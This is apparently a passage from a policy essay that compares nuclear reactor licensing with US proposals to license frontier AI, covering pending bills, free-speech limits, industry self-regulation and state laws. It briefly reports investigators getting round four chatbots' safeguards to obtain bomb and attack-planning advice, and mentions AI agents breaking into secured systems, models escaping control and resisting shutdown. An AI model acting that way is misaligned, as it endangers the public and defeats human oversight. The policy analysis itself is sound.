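Computing power is becoming a less reliable way to decide which models a law should cover. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but the governor vetoed it in September. That month OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many larger ones at programming and almost certainly fell below that threshold. It did well partly because it used more computing power to answer each question, which a training threshold doesn't count. Using dangerous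 abilities as the trigger would be worse, because a developer could stay outside the law by not looking for them.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal has weaknesses. A company could divide its spending among subsidiaries, although banking and labour law have long dealt with this tactic. More seriously, firms that spend far less than $1 billion will eventually acquire dangerous AI abilities, and Ball and Ramakrishnan say they have no very good answer to that. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, they would invest heavily in protecting infrastructure.

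Their paper answers the general-purpose objection well, because a regulator can ask who can copy a model or who may stop a test without foreseeing every use of the model. They describe possible duties ranging from publishing basic safety information to oversight as intensive as that of nuclear plants, but they decline to choose among them and do not argue for licensing. Even some who prefer to regulate uses accept duties on developers. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) favours governing AI by default through existing law in each industry, but he calls requirements for secure training the least controversial of the current proposals.

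### How nuclear law treats a smoke detector

Nuclear law is also broader than the objection implies. Radioactive materials have many uses, from treating cancer to checking welds, and the NRC and the states base their requirements on the use and the amount rather than regulating all of them like reactors.

Most household smoke detectors contain americium with about a millionth of a curie of radioactivity. The manufacturer needs a licence, but the buyer does not. Exit signs lit by tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, come under a general licence, which the building's owner gets without applying. The owner still has to follow a few rules, such as not putting old signs in the rubbish. A hospital that treats cancer with radiation must apply for a specific licence, and its doctors must have the right training. An owner of 27 curies or more of caesium-137 also needs a security plan and background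 checks on staff who can reach the material. Some plants that sterilise medical equipment hold more than a million curies, about a trillion times as much as a smoke detector.

This scheme looks more suited to general-purpose technology than reactor licensing does. It applies the closest scrutiny to the maker, almost none to ordinary users, and an intermediate level to specialists with dangerous quantities. A similar AI law would examine the developer of a frontier model, require nothing of someone drafting letters, and require a licence from a laboratory that wanted unrestricted answers about pathogens.

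Nuclear-style licensing depends on measuring the hazard, and AI has no equivalent of the curie, a unit of radioactivity. This kind of licensing can also fail when small quantities add up. In 2007 investigators from the Government Accountability Office set up a sham company and got a genuine NRC licence in 28 days. They forged a version without its limit on quantity, and two suppliers agreed to sell them 45 industrial gauges containing radioactive material. A thousand cheap AI agents working together might likewise be more dangerous than any one of them appears, and copying a model is much easier than buying gauges.

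### Licences and free speech

Some people claim that AI models are speech, which nobody claims about nuclear reactors. The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids laws that abridge the freedom of speech, and courts are most suspicious of prior restraints, which are government bans on speech before it happens. If publishing a model is speech, requiring a licence to publish it looks like a prior restraint.

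The closest precedent is a lawsuit over encryption software. According to the legal publication Lawfare, the Berkeley doctoral student Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle in the 1990s. Export rules required him to get the State Department's approval to share it, and the department refused permission for both the code and his academic paper about it. He sued, and a federal court held that both were speech. In 1999 an appeals court agreed about source code, which programmers read and write, but did not extend its holding to object code, which machines run. The appeals court's ruling doesn't bind later courts.

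*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) applies this distinction to AI. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the training methods that engineers write in readable languages and discuss with one another. It probably doesn't protect the weights, the trillions of numbers that make up a trained model, because nobody reads them to learn what another person thinks. They expect courts to protect much of the text a model produces, as the speech of the person using it. The Lawfare article also denies that there is a general right to distribute weights. FIRE, a free-speech organisation, reads the Constitution more broadly and treats AI as a tool of expression like the printing press or the camera.

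Mark and Scher argue that even if models count as speech, courts could uphold approval rules as an administrative prior restraint. Courts have sometimes allowed officials to review speech in advance under strict procedures. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film licensing, the Supreme Court said the censor must go to court quickly and prove its case there. Mark and Scher think the hearings and appeals in an approval system would provide enough protection. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants strict limits on AI development. MIRI's *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* page calls the analysis a starting point, not the final word.

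Reactor-style licensing fits poorly with the film rules, which require a censor to prove its case quickly. A reactor applicant has to prove its own case and may wait years for a decision. If courts applied the film rules to AI licences, licensing would look more like the draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October, under which the government must persuade a judge before it can block a model.

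Courts may be more lenient with a licence that doesn't depend on what anyone says. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that permits for events in Chicago's parks didn't need the procedural safeguards it requires for censorship schemes, because the permits didn't depend on the message. A regulator that checked whether a developer's test computers could reach the internet wouldn't be judging the model's words either, but one that refused a licence because the model explained nerve agents probably would be. The First Amendment may therefore be a smaller obstacle to licensing containment and security, which are also the areas reviewers understand best.

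Lighter rules face the same constitutional question. Federal courts have blocked election deepfake laws in California and Hawaii, and *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) warns that disclosure rules can be vulnerable too. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged a California law that makes developers publish information about their training data. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, a judge refused in March 2026 to suspend the law but saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win. The case is on appeal.

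Mark and Scher expect administrative law to be the larger obstacle to approval rules. Congress would probably have to pass a statute, and an agency's usual procedures may be too slow for AI. In June 2026 the federal government avoided both problems by applying export controls to Anthropic's models, the same kind of power it had used against Bernstein. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, notes that this came ten days after the president's order disclaiming mandatory licensing. Anthropic complied, so the episode did little to settle whether such controls restrain speech.

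### What evidence would favour each side

The two sides also disagree about what counts as evidence. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's 2024 bill, he and several members of Congress objected that nobody had observed the catastrophes it was meant to prevent. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) criticises this standard. The criticism is right when the first clear proof would be the disaster itself, but some evidence could arrive much sooner.

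The spread of hacking ability will provide some evidence on whether defenders can adapt. If open-weight models keep trailing the best closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, anyone will be able to download a model nearly as capable at those tasks as the best of September 2026 by about the spring of 2027. If the damage from cyberattacks then stays near its earlier trend, that would be good evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view that defenders can adapt. A sharp rise in successful attacks on hospitals and utilities would suggest that the ability itself is the danger, but it would also show how little an American licence can do once an ability has spread.

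It would also help to run a better biology trial, using current models and people with some laboratory training, since a model might turn them into a threat. If 10 percent of them could complete the hard steps with the internet alone, researchers would need about 200 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a doubling of that rate with a model's help. A clear increase would favour checking models before release, while no increase would favour spending the money on DNA screening and laboratory security.

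If incident reports showed that serious failures mostly began in hospitals, banks and power companies that had set up a sound model badly, sector regulators would be the right people to act. The best-known incidents of 2026 began in developers' own tests, which favours regulating developers. Those incidents may not be representative, because the leading developers were under heavy scrutiny and a small firm might never notice that its AI had broken into something.

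Researchers could also measure how well models' results before release predict their behaviour afterwards, by comparing how often each model misbehaves in the developer's tests with how often it does so in a law firm, a hospital and a software company. If models that misbehaved less in the tests also misbehaved less in all three workplaces, a licence based on the tests would be useful to each of them. If models that did well in the tests often did badly in the hospital, the hospital's regulator would have to test them there even if they were licensed.

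## Which parts of reactor licensing the four features support

Congress could copy only some parts of reactor licensing for AI, and six matter here. A company needs the NRC's permission to start, and it bears the burden of proof in getting that permission. Once the plant is running, inspectors stay on site and the company must report what goes wrong. The company must also carry insurance and shut the plant down if the NRC orders it to.

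### Six parts and four features

The table marks which of the four shared features are good reasons to copy each part of reactor licensing for frontier AI. "Partly" means the reason is weak or holds only under some conditions.

| Part of reactor licensing | Few developers | Small chance of catastrophe | Harm to the public | Reliance on the developer's analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to start | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
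| Burden of proof on the applicant | No | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Standing inspection | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Incident reporting | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Compulsory insurance | Counts against it | Partly | Yes | No |
| Power to stop | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |

Only the chance of catastrophe is enough by itself to justify requiring permission. If the first warning may come too late, someone outside the company has to examine the model before the danger begins. The other three features also support licensing, but lighter rules would achieve much of the same result. Having few developers makes licensing cheap to run, but a binding standard also stops rivals from undercutting one another on safety, and a disclosure law can make a company hand over its tests.

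The main reason to put the burden of proof on an AI developer is that it holds the evidence about its own model and can produce it more easily than anyone else. The chance of catastrophe supports this only partly, because the burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. For a very capable model the evidence may always be inconclusive, and the developer would then be refused a licence whatever it did.

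Maggie Hassan, a Democratic senator from New Hampshire, wants Congress to adopt such a rule. She will chair the Senate's homeland security committee from January 2027. According to NHPR's *Hassan says AI regulation, investigating tech outages will be top priorities* (2026), she would bar companies from releasing a new model until they prove that its safeguards would stop people from planning an attack with it. At her request, the Government Accountability Office had four undercover investigators try to get round the safeguards of four popular chatbots. Within about 12 hours they had succeeded with all four, and had obtained instructions for building a bomb and advice on which events to target and where to park.

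The study is good evidence that the safeguards were weak, but poorer evidence of how much the advice would help a terrorist, since some of it, such as where to park, is easy to find without a chatbot. Read literally, Hassan's rule would have kept all four products off the market. A workable version would need to specify how much resistance is enough, for example that a skilled team fails after 200 hours of trying.

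Standing inspection and incident reporting have the broadest support in the table. Before anyone is hurt, inspectors can see whether a company does what it claims in its safety analysis. Inspection is affordable because there are few companies to inspect. An AI authority that spent ten times as many hours on each of ten developers as the NRC spends on a reactor would need about 300 full-time people.

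Incident reporting depends on three of the four features. Near misses are the best available evidence about accidents that have not happened yet, the people at risk need to hear about them, and often only the developer knows they happened. Reporting doesn't depend on having few companies, since aviation authorities collect reports from many thousands of pilots.

The purpose of insurance is to compensate victims. Having few developers makes this harder, because five companies can't spread a loss as widely as the owners of 95 reactors can. An insurer would have to rely on much the same company documents as a regulator, so the regulator's reliance on them is no argument for insurance.

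An authority, and not only the developer, should be able to stop a test, because the developer bears the cost of stopping while much of the risk of continuing falls on the public. It can easily find a few American companies and order them to stop, but it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. It may also learn of the danger too late if it relies on the company's own reports.

Congress could require inspections and reports, and give officials the power to stop a training run, without requiring companies to get permission first. Officials need to know what happens inside a company to use that power well, and reports are of little use if officials can't act on them. One strong reason can be enough to justify requiring permission as well, so counting the entries in the table doesn't settle the question. The case for requiring permission depends heavily on how likely a catastrophe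 without warning is.

### Banks, drugs and aircraft

Americans also need a public authority's approval to open a bank, sell a new drug or build a new type of airliner. The applicant has to make the case for approval. Officials inspect the company afterwards, the law requires reports when something goes wrong, and the authority can close the bank, withdraw the drug or ground the aircraft. Insurance requirements vary more. Banks must insure their deposits and pay higher premiums if they take more risk, and airlines must carry insurance for people on the ground, but federal law does not require drug companies to insure against harm to patients.

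The features of nuclear power that seem to call for licensing can't be unique to it, and other licensed industries lack some of them.

| Feature | Reactors | Banks | New drugs | Airliners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few companies | Yes | No, more than 4,000 | No | Yes |
| Small chance of catastrophe | Yes | Yes, a financial crisis | Rarely | Hundreds of deaths in a crash |
| Harm to people outside the deal | Yes | Yes | Mostly patients | Mostly passengers |
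| Reliance on the applicant's analysis | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |

The drug industry has many companies, and a bad drug mostly harms the people who take it, yet Food and Drug Administration approval is about as demanding as any licence in American law, mainly because patients can't judge a pill for themselves. A feature shared by reactors and frontier AI is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for licensing, and someone could reasonably favour licensing AI while thinking reactors a poor model.

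Federal examiners are permanently assigned to the largest banks. When a bank fails, officials often close it on a Friday and reopen it under a new owner on Monday. That is a useful precedent for AI, because hospitals and businesses that depend on a model would suffer if an authority shut down its developer overnight.

Drug companies test a new medicine on a few dozen volunteers, then on a few hundred people, then often on several thousand, exposing more people as the evidence grows. An AI developer could widen access in the same way, first to vetted testers and later to the public. This approach works for harm that is common and limited. Even if nobody dies in a trial of 3,000 patients, the death rate could still be about 1 in 1,000, and starting small doesn't help if a single copy of a model can break out of a laboratory.

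Aircraft certification shows how badly relying on the applicant can go wrong. The Federal Aviation Administration lets a manufacturer's own employees do much of the approval work for it. On the Boeing 737 MAX, they and the agency accepted software that could push the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people, and the United States grounded the aircraft only after China and the European Union had.

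The aviation industry also learned from crashes how to prevent later ones. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*, a columnist's defence of the administration's approach, notes that early aeroplanes were deadly and that it took decades of regulation and research to make flying safe. The columnist doubts that anyone can certify a model as safe, because safety tests depend on knowledge from past mistakes. He adds that anyone who believes people could lose control of AI must regard it as the first technology that doesn't allow learning from mistakes.

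Nuclear engineers would dispute that frontier AI is the first technology whose accidents are too severe to learn from by trial and error. They have spent half a century trying to prevent such accidents by analysing hypothetical ones, layering their defences and studying near misses. These practices, along with liability pooled across the industry, are the most distinctive parts of the nuclear model. Legislators could copy drug regulation if they only wanted the power to approve products, or bank regulation if they wanted to supervise companies.

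### INPO, the industry's own inspectors

The American nuclear industry also polices itself. In October 1979 a presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident criticised the operators' complacency and urged the industry to set its own standards of excellence. Two months later the power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every company that runs an American power reactor belongs to it.

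INPO works by peer review. Roughly every two years, a team of about 20 people, including some from other power companies, spends a couple of weeks at a plant. They watch the operators at work and in the simulator, look at maintenance and training, and question managers. INPO then gives the plant a confidential rating from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The chief executives of all the member companies learn at an annual meeting how their plants compare, so a bad rating is embarrassing in front of their peers.

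Poor INPO ratings also cost the companies money. Their mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, covers damage to their plants and considers the ratings when it sets premiums. Unlike the shared Price-Anderson premium, these premiums give each company a financial reason to improve its own plant.

Embarrassment and insurance premiums were not always enough to make owners act. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, with little result. In March 1987 the NRC learned that operators had been sleeping in the control room and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then told the owner's board that management was to blame, and the company's top executives left. The plant stayed closed for about two years. INPO had identified the problem, but the owner acted only after the NRC shut the plant down.

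David Victor's Los Angeles Times article argues for copying INPO. He separates two jobs that people call regulation. One is learning about new risks and spreading the lessons, which INPO does. The other is setting binding rules and punishing companies that break them. He thinks that AI executives who ask for "regulation" mostly mean learning, and that other companies, and apparently the Trump administration, resist regulation because they fear punishment. Keeping the two jobs separate could persuade all of them to take part. He credits INPO with making plants safer and more profitable, and notes that a global body modelled on it now helps review nearly every reactor in the world.

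He also argues that review by people who don't know what to look for can be worse than none, and that the industry has the best experts. He concedes that AI companies won't lend key employees to inspect a rival or let their secrets leave the building, so he proposes hiring the many engineers who worry about AI and paying them enough to keep them. He also considers Anthropic's plan for embedded evaluators too dependent on the company.

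Secrecy is probably a bigger obstacle than he allows. Most power companies in 1979 had local monopolies, so an engineer from Ohio could inspect a control room in Georgia without taking customers away. An AI reviewer who learned how a rival trains its models would have knowledge worth billions. INPO also relies on confidentiality to keep its reviews candid, so its AI counterpart would tell the public very little.

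The threat of government action matters even more. Victor says that industries regulate themselves partly from fear of stricter rules, and that the American government seems to have lost the ability to intervene credibly. If so, an AI version of INPO would lack the threat that made the owner of Peach Bottom give in. He also doubts that the AI incidents so far were bad enough to inspire a serious scheme. Peer reviewers can also miss problems, whether or not a regulator backs them. INPO's regular reviews of Davis-Besse did not prevent the corrosion of the reactor lid.

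INPO therefore works best as a supplement to licensing. It inspects plants, shares lessons among them, and can impose a modest financial penalty through the insurer, but it can't refuse permission or order a plant to stop.

### A private regulator with public backing

The plans that Demis Hassabis and the US Treasury floated in July 2026 instead follow the model of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that brokerage firms fund. The Securities and Exchange Commission oversees FINRA, approves its rules and hears appeals against its penalties.

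Eastland and Cook report that Hassabis wants a board of independent technical experts to review models and work with government agencies and the national laboratories on tests for cyberattacks and biological threats. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop the administration's version, which would let Wall Street and the AI companies jointly shape the safety standards. That month the White House chief of staff was reviewing it, and the president had not yet reviewed it. It was unclear what tests the body would run.

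If Congress made membership of an AI body compulsory and let the body expel companies, the industry would be running a licensing system. Neither plan seems to have settled whether Congress would do this. A broker that deals with the public must by law belong to FINRA, which can expel it, so membership is in effect a licence. INPO has no such legal hold over its members. If membership of the AI body were voluntary, an unhappy company could leave.

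### What the bills would take

A reactor stays off until the NRC acts. The AI proposals in Washington differ most on what happens if the government does nothing.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, goes furthest. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026), companies would need authorisation from a new federal department to develop or distribute certain advanced models, and its approval before deploying them. The department could order a company to disconnect, modify or disable a dangerous system. People who recklessly broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison.

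The bill would also permanently ban superintelligence, and the scope of the ban depends on how the term is defined. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists among the definition's criteria the ability to speed up AI research, to get into secured systems without authorisation, and to keep running when a person tries to shut the system down. OpenAI's agents broke into secured systems in July. If meeting any one criterion were enough, the ban might already cover existing models. The reactor comparison doesn't support a permanent ban, because Congress created reactor licences for an industry it wanted to grow.

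Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed National AI Charter Act borrows from bank charters. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes it as a framework and not yet a bill. An AI company worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress to operate, and a new authority would approve smaller ones. Companies would have to renew their charters every ten years, and high-risk systems would have to pass tests in isolated government facilities before release. Federal inspectors could trigger a shutdown directly.

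Asking Congress to vote on individual companies is the weakest part of the plan. The NRC bases its decisions on a published record, and courts can review them, while a vote in Congress may depend on which state the company's offices are in. The framework also bars chartered companies from owning search engines, banks or drug makers, a rule that has more to do with market power than with accidents.

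According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, an older Senate bill, from 2025, would have the Energy Department evaluate AI systems trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and nobody could deploy one without complying with the programme. The department inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's weapons laboratories. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, chose a middle course in the American AI Security Act, which they introduced on 10 November. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to show powerful models to the National Security Agency before release. The agency would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to look for capabilities that could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.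 A company would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. A separate proposal for an AI Safety Board would allow 45 days' access.

A deadline of this kind prevents endless review, the worst danger of licensing. But an agency with too few experts would approve models by default, and a company might be tempted to submit its hardest case when the agency is busy.

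Other proposals would let companies release models unless the government steps in. Representative Jay Obernolte's FRONTIER Act, introduced in June, would let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The bill's other provisions mostly require companies to disclose information. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, any developer training a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations would have to report on its models and incidents. Companies with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to register, publish a safety framework and pay for an annual independent audit.

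Anthropic's bill, which Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes as an early, private draft, would make it harder to stop a model. Suspending one would require a danger from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington for the suspension, and the law would bar every other agency from suspending a model. Outside evaluators would have to tell the department of an imminent danger within 72 hours.

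The draft is narrower than it may look. A government lawyer would have struggled to use the alert that OpenAI's staff set aside on 27 June to convince a judge that a billion dollars of damage was coming. The draft follows the nuclear model more closely on reporting and inspection. It builds on the company's June framework, which The Indian Express' *Anthropic wants tougher AI rules, new safety framework seeks stronger government oversight* reports would cover models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the usual threshold. The developer would also need to have earned over $500 million a year from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research.

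Senate leaders were also negotiating a bill in September. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that the bill might let the commerce secretary ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) added that the government could block some releases and that companies could challenge the decision in federal court. Nobody had published the bill's text by then.

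*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) borrows most openly from nuclear regulation but proposes no licence. It appeared on 17 November without a named author. Federal agencies and national laboratories would have six months to publish a scale of AI hazards, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, with safeguards for each level. The scale would be based on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. Federal examiners would work inside the leading developers with full access to their models. The framework doesn't specify what an examiner could do if a company refused to fix a fault.

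Six months is very little time to develop a scale that nobody knows how to build. The Energy Department sorts its facilities largely by how much radioactive material they hold and how far it could spread. Biosafety levels are the better precedent, because experts assign them by judging how a germ spreads and whether a treatment exists, without needing a unit of measurement.

| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | If the government does nothing |
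|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar's ban | Introduced, in committee | Covered models stay unreleased |
| Jayapal's charter | Outline only | Companies can't operate |
| Gottheimer and Lawler's review | Introduced, in committee | Release once the deadline passes |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced, under revision | Release goes ahead |
| Anthropic's draft | Private draft | Release goes ahead |
| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | Unsigned outline | Release goes ahead, with examiners on site |
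| Hassabis and Treasury plans | Under discussion in July | Not settled |

The history of American reactors shows that licensing can make an expensive technology more expensive, but not that licensing alone can end its construction. Opponents of making AI releases wait for the government often blame the NRC for ending reactor construction. No company that applied for a reactor after the agency opened in 1975 had one running until 2023, when the first new unit at Vogtle started. The agency did add to costs, especially by ordering changes to half-built plants after the Three Mile Island accident, and delays were expensive for companies paying interest. But orders had almost stopped before the accident. Growth in electricity demand, which had been about 7 percent a year, slowed sharply after the 1973 oil crisis, interest rates soared, and utilities cancelled plants they no longer needed. AI companies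 have no shortage of demand, so a slow regulator would do harm mainly through delay. A fixed deadline for each review, as in Gottheimer and Lawler's bill, is a sensible precaution.

### Rules already in force

Federal rules for frontier AI are mostly voluntary. Nobody can enforce the White House accord of 29 September 2026 in court, so it resembles INPO, the nuclear industry's self-regulatory body, without the NRC's legal authority behind it.

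The export controls of June 2026 showed that the government can nevertheless stop a model. They barred only foreign nationals from Anthropic's best models, but Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, presumably because it could not reliably tell which users were foreign. OpenAI then had to restrict GPT-5.6 to approved organisations for two weeks (De Mooy 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). Officials published no criteria for either decision.

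In June, then, Washington used the NRC's most drastic power without the rest of the system. De Mooy accepts that a security review before release is reasonable, but wants published thresholds, fixed deadlines and officials who answer for the results. She points out that encryption export rules long specified the exact key length that triggered a review, while the government kept its assessment methods secret. An AI rule could likewise specify the hacking ability that triggers a review while the test stayed secret.

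State laws impose more definite duties, though none requires a licence. California's law has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 (Tam, *United States*). Both target companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. New York will require companies to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits from 2028. Together, these states have adopted incident reporting and a mild form of inspection.

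California may go further. On 18 November Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that would have the state set baseline safety standards, require independent testing during training, development and deployment, and be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap the use of AI to design its own successors (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). The recommendations are not law, and Newsom leaves office in January, so the next governor and the legislature will decide what becomes of them.

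### After the midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the new majorities at no fewer than 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Every bill now before Congress lapses when the new Congress meets in January, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Leadership of September's Senate negotiations will also change, because two of the three senators leading them, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz, will lose their positions as majority leader and committee chair.

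In an exit poll that Crowell & Moring's survey cites, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. This gives only limited support for licensing because the question combined AI with data centres. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures restricting data centres, so many may have been thinking of electricity bills.

The Senate normally needs 60 votes to end debate on a bill, so Democrats would need four Republican votes. President Trump, whose June order disclaimed any mandatory licensing, can veto any bill that passes. If every member voted, overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, which is 31 and 11 more than Democrats have. A federal licence for frontier AI is therefore unlikely before his term ends in January 2029, unless an accident changes his mind or his party's.

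Incident reporting, audits and an emergency power to stop have better prospects because some Republicans already support them, though the parties may still disagree on the details. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would expand incident reporting, require audits where AI helps build new models, and override only state laws weaker than the federal one.

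The two sides may bargain over whether federal law overrides state law. Anthropic's draft would replace some state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, and a single national rule would be valuable to any company that would otherwise answer to several states. The states' position is getting stronger. Democrats flipped six governorships in November and will hold 30, and governors can sign AI safety laws without the president's approval.
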